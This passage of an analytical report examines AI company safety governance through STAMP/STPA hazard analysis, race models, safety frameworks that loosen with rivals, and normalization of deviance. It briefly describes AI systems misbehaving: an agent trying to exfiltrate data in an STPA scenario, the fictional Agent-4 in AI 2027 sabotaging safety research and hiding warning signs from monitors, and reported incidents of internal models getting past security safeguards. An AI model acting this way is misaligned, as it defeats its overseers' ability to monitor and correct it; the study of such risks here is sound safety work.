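Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative to the Swiss cheese model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints, and accidents happen when control is not good enough to keep it there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP to AI.

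The basic unit is a loop with four parts:

- a controller, which may be a person, a team or a program;
- the process that it controls;
- control actions, which are the instructions that the controller gives;
- feedback, which tells the controller what the process is doing.

The controller also has a process model, its own picture of the state of the process. A loop can fail even if every part does what its designers intended. For example, managers may follow the rules and base an AI model's limits on accurate tests from last month, but set the limits too loose because the model has since gained new tools.

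The control loops form a hierarchy, with instructions passing down and feedback passing up. Engineers control the model, managers control the engineers through budgets and deadlines, the board controls the managers, and regulators control the company. Reason also looked as high as top managers and regulators, but Leveson makes the upward flow of information part of the structure, so an analyst has to ask what people at each level know.

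One defect can disturb control at several levels. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm whose decisions are hard to understand. Its opacity is a problem for the caseworker who uses it, the citizen affected by the decision and the ombudsman who investigates a complaint. All three need an explanation that the algorithm doesn't provide, so they aren't independent checks on a bad decision.

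Control can also fail at the level of the regulator. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Leveson's book, an AI regulator may lack the capacity to analyse what it learns, or companies may lobby or capture it so that it doesn't act even with adequate information and powers. Regulation may also be too slow. The post quotes Leveson's remark that standards "can take years to develop or change", while AI developers release new models every few months.

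### Working through a release decision

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is STAMP's method for finding hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an early attempt to adapt it to AI, covers the processes of developing and operating a system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four stages: identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

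Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside an AI company. They built a generic company from public documents, so their findings are not claims about any particular developer. One example of how the stages fit together is the company's decision to use a new model more widely internally.

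A loss is an outcome that the people responsible consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues include losing human control over the company's infrastructure or code in their list of losses. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The hazard they identify is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must match or exceed both at all times.

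This hazard can appear without anyone damaging a safeguard. An unchanged monitor that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's, and an inspector looking for new holes in the monitor would find none.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can widen the model's use, who can narrow it, and what they know when they decide. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published rules named someone who could widen deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it again. A company may have such a person without mentioning them in public documents.

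They found a similar gap behind the technical safeguards. Public documents describe access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, but not who writes the policy each one enforces. If one team writes all four policies to the same deadline, the four layers have a common cause of failure that a list of them would not show.

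To find unsafe control actions, Mylius checks each control action for four ways it could create a hazard. The table shows these checks for widening and narrowing a model's use.

| How the action can be unsafe | Widening use | Narrowing use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Usually harmless, unless the new model repairs a fault in the old one | The model stays in wide use after its abilities have outgrown the safeguards |
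| Someone takes it and creates a hazard | Managers approve a model that the safeguards cannot contain | Staff withdraw a model that other safeguards rely on |
| The timing or order is wrong | Approval comes before the testers finish | The restriction comes after the model has altered the company's code |
| The duration is wrong | A temporary approval before an audit never ends | The restriction ends before anyone has fixed the fault |

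Doing nothing is mostly safe when a company is deciding whether to widen use, but dangerous when it is deciding whether to narrow it. A company with a clear procedure only for widening use therefore lacks the procedure that matters more in an emergency.

**Loss scenarios.** The last stage is where the organisation comes in. Mylius gives a scenario in which a company's security team detects an AI agent trying to send out secret data but delays shutting it down, because of competitive or economic pressure to finish important research. Mylius lists four causes:

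- the goals of fast research and security conflict;
- the team wrongly believes that it can finish the task safely with extra monitoring;
- the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist;
- the people deciding underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The detector worked, so someone testing each layer separately would record a success. But the data still leaks, and the company has learnt that it can override its security rules for business reasons.

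The same causes could easily lead managers to approve a model before the testers finish. More testing would do little good if the testers cannot delay the decision. It would be better to agree beforehand who can stop a release and on what evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe a practice of this kind among engineers who keep large websites running. Their managers agree in advance on how much failure is acceptable, and the engineers hold back new features once a service exceeds that amount. Senior managers can overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review.

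STPA has clear limits. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents. STPA also gives no probabilities, and they consider numerical modelling unworkable for loss of control because there is no accepted way to break the event into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are immature. Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether companies should train or deploy more capable systems at all, which may be the most important control action.

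There is also little evidence that STPA works better than other methods. Mylius says other systematic methods might find the same causes. The most concrete result comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That was Google's own assessment, and it concerned the reliability of its services, not AI catastrophe.

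Even so, STPA can suggest where to look for the reasons that layers fail together. The probability models of AI catastrophe need a figure for how often this happens, but they don't offer a way to look for the reasons. Using one of their other methods, Carlucci and colleagues conclude that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. An estimate based on the safeguards as they were at launch would not account for that erosion.

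### Does the Swiss cheese model treat failure as random?

Kroll and colleagues dismiss the Swiss cheese model in a parenthesis, as an older model in which "failure is assumed to be random". Leveson made this criticism more fully in 2011, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote. She called Reason's model another version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which one event triggers the next. She added that it assumes independent barriers and some randomness in how the holes line up, and that it ignores underlying causes other than missing barriers.

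Reason's own writing contradicts most of this. He traced holes to decisions by managers and designers, and his doubts about chance go back to the start of his work on error. In the early 1970s, while making tea and feeding a cat, he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. Larouzee and Le Coze report that he did not consider the mistake random, because he was doing two similar things at once. His 1990 definition of error excludes failures due to "some chance agency". He did accept that chance could play a part in the final trigger of an accident.

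In 1995 Reason published a vertical diagram of his model that is very close to Leveson's approach. It shows two routes to an accident, one through human error and one through failed defences. It includes two-way arrows for feedback and presents the accident as a loss of control over risks. Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that used it.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins answers Leveson point by point. He explains that in a row of dominoes, each fall is enough to cause the next. In Reason's model, each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not enough to cause it, because the next barrier would normally hold. Leveson's charges also conflict with each other, because if the slices were dominoes, the failure of one would always bring down the next, and they could hardly be independent.

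Hopkins, who defends Reason's model, concedes that barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he blames the barriers for this and not the model. He also makes the common-cause argument. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, and that the reasons lead back to organisational causes, possibly only a few of them.

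Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm, with clients including British Airways and the US nuclear regulator, and that such success invites criticism of a model from people selling other methods. But readers can check the texts, which support Reason on randomness.

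The critics have a much better case against the simplified picture. Larouzee and Le Coze write that, as far as they know, all the criticisms concern the 2000 version, which shows slices and holes but no causes. Most of the borrowing in AI writing is from that version, and someone who knew the model only from AI writers' diagrams could reasonably think that it treats failure as chance.

Reason admitted that his full model has a different weakness, which is that no experiment could refute it. He never meant it to be a scientific model in that sense. In 1997 he also worried that investigators had gone too far in looking for causes remote from the accident. Someone who blames a race for every failed AI safeguard could make the same mistake. STPA offers some protection, because the analyst has to show which decision the pressure to race changed, who made it and what they knew at the time.

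## How can competition weaken several safeguards at once?

A rival's progress can weaken every layer in an AI company's stack, because the layers share a release date, staff, computing power and managers. The argument has three steps:

1. A rival catches up or pulls ahead, so the company brings its next release forward.
2. Testing, monitoring, security and review all get less time and money.
3. Managers accept weaker evidence of safety, because waiting for better evidence now costs more.

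The public evidence for the first step is mostly press reports and executives' statements. The evidence for the second step is better but indirect. The third step is partly documented, because companies have written versions of it into their safety frameworks, which are published rules on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

### Less time and money

The best-known reports of shorter testing concern OpenAI. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers were getting days for work that once took months. These accounts don't show how much of the change was due to competition. OpenAI was also automating some of its tests, which could shorten a review without making it worse.

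Time pressure seems to make tests worse. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this schedule forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to get a model to show everything it can do. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, and that the latest round had finished three days late, which had improved its quality. The episode is good evidence that haste weakens tests, but it doesn't show that competition causes haste, because the deadline came from a safety rule rather than a rival.

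Faster development can have the same effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. If new models arrive twice as often and the testing team doesn't grow, the testers have half as long for each one. Anthropic's July 2026 revision lets its risk reports describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. That probably makes the reports more thorough, but at the pace of late 2026 a month-old description could miss something important.

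The clearest sign that safeguards share resources is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. These decisions strengthened four kinds of protection at once, and the opposite decisions would presumably weaken all four.

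Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many had presumably gone unnoticed while it worked at its earlier pace, but the number doesn't measure how serious they were.

The announcement is weaker evidence about testing before release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in releases, but Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building the model, from November to January. The delay gives the safeguards time to improve, but it doesn't show that finished models will be tested for longer.

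Computing power is another shared resource. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% of compute. A company that fell behind could recover some of that compute by monitoring less.

Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how much competition limits a cautious company. He wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. The difference may be partly because the shorter wait is an experiment. But a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals three months to catch up, whereas a law would make every developer wait.

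### A race with one number for safety

The best-known mathematical model of this pressure is ten years older than Anthropic's first framework. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

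score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can greatly improve its position in the race by dropping its precautions. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

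The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

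s = μ/(en)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make cuts more attractive. The gain in speed stays the same, but each team expects to win less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or every team's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster.

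| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. In the five-team case with no information, halving enmity (e) cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%.

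Adding teams usually increases the risk. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce it if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be about as cautious as its lead allows. The same idea appears in company policy and in fiction.

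The race is a common cause in this model, but it has no separate layers to act on, because s covers testing, security and everything else at once. The layered analyses have separate layers but mostly lack a common cause. We can combine the two by letting s be the success rate of each of four layers that otherwise fail independently, and keeping the rest of the model the same. The winner's AI then causes a disaster only if all four layers fail, which has probability (1 − s)⁴.

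With five teams and no information, a single layer gave s = 0.4 and a 60% risk. If the teams kept to that level, four layers would reduce the risk to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But extra layers make the prize more valuable, since the winner's AI is more likely to be safe, and they make each cut in s slightly less harmful. The teams therefore cut s to about 0.25, and the risk settles at about 32%. Four layers are still much better than one, but the race removes a good part of the benefit. The numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumption that one level of effort sets the quality of all four layers.

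Later race models change what the competitors choose, but the contrast seems to hold for them too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes multiple rounds, and each team is either safe or unsafe. Safe teams give up some payoff and move more slowly, but only unsafe teams risk a setback. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model and keeps its single level of safety. A variant in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has one rate of disaster, which changes with the time a developer chooses, so waiting is worthwhile only if this rate falls fast enough to make up for a smaller prize. All three treat safety as one quantity, so they can show that a race reduces it, but not whether testing, security or monitoring suffers first, or whether all suffer together.

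### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies' written rules show the third step more directly. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

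OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still applied it on 1 September, when it classed a model as critical for cybersecurity for the first time in *Path to Astra*. *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 announcement, so the clause about rivals apparently still stood during the framework's most serious test so far.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers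 would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The recommendations and Anthropic's own plan differ partly in the standard of evidence. The most demanding threshold covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. At that threshold, the recommendations call for a strong argument that nobody, including employees with the highest level of access, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of the model's behaviour, and published reports with outside review. A company could complete all of these substantial measures and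 still be unable to make the strong argument.

Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These promises don't cover the ordinary race, in which a close rival has weak safeguards or outsiders don't know how good its safeguards are, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then.

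Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the change as meaning that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. The policy's text is looser than that, since it doesn't require a rival to have released anything. GovAI, a research organisation, was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

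Google DeepMind had a similar provision in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that these safeguards do society much less good if only one company applies them.

That reasoning is sound for misuse but weak for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever capable model has the worst safeguards, so one company's strict filters achieve less once another company has released a similar model without them. But a rival's badly supervised system doesn't make a company's own system safer, and each additional one is another chance of disaster. A clause that covers both kinds of risk therefore allows a company to lower its standard for loss of control for a reason that applies only to misuse.

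Clauses like these also connect safeguards at companies that share no staff, code or managers. Suppose three companies have adopted OpenAI's wording. The first releases a dangerous model with very few safeguards. The second relaxes its requirements but stays more protective than the first. The third, which now has two less protective rivals, relaxes its own requirements but stays more protective than both. The second and third have followed their policies, yet the first company's decision has weakened safeguards at all three. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop the process, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met. Each company could also truthfully say that its own adjustment adds only a little risk.

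Written standards have sometimes risen, however. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of one important type on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now, but it would raise the standard of evidence and apply it before release.

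### A warning sign in "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, the outcome depends on a decision of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on a model called Agent-4 for much of its research. The company's safety staff find several warning signs. Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Adding random noise to the model also makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging the work. The staff want to stop using Agent-4 until they know more, but a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

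Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. The company retrains Agent-4 and adds monitoring, the warning signs disappear, and the model designs a successor loyal to itself. Humanity eventually dies out. In the other, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Staff investigate Agent-4, confirm that it has been working against them, shut it down and return to older models. The government also gives OpenBrain much of its American competitors' computing power, which lengthens its lead.

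The probes and tests work equally well in both endings. In the first, rivalry damages more than one of the layers that come after them. The investigators run out of time, the quick retraining removes the signs that the monitors were looking for, and the committee takes their absence as reassurance. In the second, OpenBrain gets a longer lead along with stricter safeguards, which also fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows.

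The scenario is fiction, so it can't show how a real committee would vote. The near-even split suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the vote could plausibly go either way.

### When competition rewards safety

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safeguards, in what he calls a race to the top. His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He accepts that the race to the bottom is very real, and that a company must be near the front to have the most influence, and being there speeds up the whole field.

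An executive with an obvious interest in this account gave it, but the mechanism is believable, and Anthropic has put part of it in writing. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but worries that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in. He objects more strongly that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. On that view, other companies could copy all its practices while the race towards more powerful systems continued.

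Recent delays are better evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got past security safeguards. Anthropic followed with its own delay two months later, which Amodei described as proactive and not a response to an incident. Both companies went ahead despite acknowledging that delay would hurt them competitively. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after its announcement, so investors did not obviously mind. One morning's trading proves little, especially as Nolan also describes rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which may have attracted buyers. Anthropic was also at the forefront of the field, and under the race model, leaders have room for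 some caution.

Customers and recruits can only reward what they can see. They notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or leaks private data, but few can tell whether a company has a good monitor on the models it uses internally. Competition may therefore strengthen some layers while leaving others short of resources. It would then be a less complete common cause than the three-step argument suggests, though the layers left short would be the ones that outsiders find hardest to check.

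Liability could reach some of these hidden layers, because a court can examine a company's internal records after an accident. It could also change who bears the loss, about which the race models make different assumptions. In *To regulate or not*, the careless team bears the loss, which gives it a reason to be safe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every player, and they deploy early however large the catastrophe is. A company that expects to suffer as much from a rival's disaster as from its own gains little by holding back. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

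A company that has to pay for the damage it causes is closer to the careless team in the first of these models. Liability works best for harms the company can afford to pay for. Damages can't exceed what the company and its insurers own, so a disaster that would cost ten times that amount deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it. Amodei and Mowshowitz, who disagree about much else, both want to keep liability but think it isn't enough without regulation.

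## What is known about safety culture and outside oversight at AI companies?

Outsiders know a fair amount about the rules AI companies have written for themselves, but very little about what happens when those rules would delay or block a release. Several people who left OpenAI have said that the company put products ahead of safety, but a few resignations can't show how common this is. Outside oversight is easier to assess because laws and many company policies are public. It grew in 2025 and 2026, though the companies still do most of the checking themselves.

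### How breaking a safety norm becomes normal

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies face the same organisational dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of the Challenger launch, for how people come to accept departures from a safety norm that have not yet caused harm. The people who authorised that launch sincerely believed it was safe, because the information their organisation had given them supported this belief.

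Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms:

1. production pressure: safety work comes to look like friction, until the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous;
2. false assurance from past success: people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety;
3. structural secrecy: the division of labour and the chain of command keep warnings from the people who could act on them, even if nobody is hiding anything;
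4. erosion of independent oversight: a regulator and a company get used to working together, and trust replaces checking.

All four are latent conditions in Reason's sense, and each affects more than one safeguard layer. For example, if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to wait, it falls on the tester, the security engineer and the review board.

A simple calculation shows the mistake in the second mechanism. If every release carried a 10% chance of disaster, a company would still have about a 35% chance of making ten releases without one. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, especially if each model is more capable than the last.

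Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had long dealt with minor anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat each one as a crisis. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. People at the plant had relevant safety information, but it had never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it.

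### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is their main example of eroded oversight. When Airbus announced the competing A320neo, Boeing decided to modify the 737 instead of designing a new plane. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

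Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only in rare situations, but during development it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that found it acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

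The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was supposed to catch such problems. But Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis, and a Congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the process. Certification was a less independent layer than it appeared, because many of the people carrying it out worked for a company rushing to catch up with Airbus.

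### Which parts of the comparison rest on evidence?

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies. Their claim about oversight has the best support, since published documents show that the companies define their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what to do about the results. "Erosion" is a slightly odd word for this, though, because the FAA had decades of experience and authority to lose, whereas AI companies have never had a regulator of that kind. "Governance gap" is a better term, since no outside body has the power, access and skill to check them.

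There is also some evidence of production pressure, such as the shortened tests at OpenAI. But Barkett and colleagues go further and say that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA. They cite the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and papers on race rhetoric and on cooperation between AI companies. These are works of theory and policy, so the claim rests mostly on analogy. If companies adopted OpenAI's proposal that developers be required to document safety before continuing a training run, the burden would return to the developer.

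False assurance is partly documented, because companies present test results as evidence of safety. It is plausible that each release without an incident also makes it harder to argue for stricter standards, but showing this would require evidence from the meetings where managers make decisions. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face shows that a record without incidents can end suddenly, but it does not show that managers had been relying on that record.

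The general pattern seems to be common in other industries. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They chose their own three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their argument. The full record of normalization of deviance exists only after a disaster, so they can't prove that it is happening now. Engineers can measure erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. They also acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness won't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, but admit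 that this is easier to assert than to verify.

The frequent revisions of safety frameworks could mean that companies are learning, in which case the revisions should follow new information about safety, or that deviance is becoming normal, in which case they should follow competitors' moves. The revisions so far show signs of both. Anthropic made its tests less frequent after finding that rushed ones were worse, which looks like learning. The clauses that let companies relax safeguards when rivals have weaker ones look more like normalization. A researcher who recorded only whether the wording had become more permissive would miss this difference.

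### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left a month earlier because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. William Saunders, another former employee, gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September. According to Barkett and colleagues, several of the public accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible harm.

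Barkett and colleagues use the departures as evidence of structural secrecy, but Leike's, at least, fits production pressure better. He was an executive, so he could presumably put his case to the people in charge, and his complaint was about their priorities. The two problems need different remedies, because a better reporting line helps warnings reach managers but doesn't help when managers have already heard a warning and rejected it.

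Public resignations are also a biased sample. Staff who think their company handles risk well have little reason to announce it, and some who disagree may have signed agreements that keep them quiet. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, describes a dispute at OpenAI over agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company and included clauses under which they could lose their shares. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies responded with an open letter calling for a "right to warn". The next month, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. Silence from former staff before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no concerns.

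### Grading companies from the outside

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. They considered 37 indicators and evidence available up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators within an area, but not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and also scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points.

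| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero in the last column could mean a bad policy, a private one or none at all. None of the nine scored any points for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether the person who spoke up had faced retaliation.

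A company with a decent policy can still behave badly. Meta scored 4.7, yet it obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, though the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. Many of the cases the reviewers saw had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so they show, at most, how a company treats dissent in general. Some of the claims also failed. A British judge dismissed all three claims by a Google employee who said that the company had punished her for reporting a manager's behaviour.

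The findings about who can stop a release are more useful. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes, and xAI's framework defines no decision-maker. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad internal use, so the finished results could not have prevented harm during that period. These organisational weaknesses limit the value of even an excellent test, and an outsider can find them by reading published documents.

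The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture. A company can probably raise its grade by publishing more, without changing what it does. Two of the information-sharing indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call for a temporary ban on superintelligence, which provide little evidence of how well a safeguard works.

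Staff surveys would be more direct evidence. The institute's standard for a good reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute cites no such survey in its entries for the nine companies, though some companies may run them and keep the results private.

Even good records can be hard to interpret. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told a 2024 workshop that people may stop reporting accidents if their organisation rewards them for having none. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people keep quiet because of oppressive hierarchies, or because they fear seeming incompetent or negative. Both comments are summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Few internal reports could therefore mean that a company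 is safe or that its staff are afraid to speak up. A lack of leaks is similarly ambiguous. The institute counts it in a company's favour because it may mean that managers deal with problems internally, but fear of a lawsuit would also discourage leaks.

An outsider would need to know three things to judge how an AI company behaves under pressure: how often managers have overruled safety objections, how much time testers asked for and got, and how many near misses staff never reported. In the two-state model, this information would help estimate how often the company is in a bad state and how badly its layers then perform. Managers have some of this information, but perhaps nobody knows how many near misses went unreported.

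### What the law asks about culture and reporting

Companies' voluntary safety commitments began to weaken before governments had a durable alternative in place, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The European Union and California have made some progress towards such an alternative.

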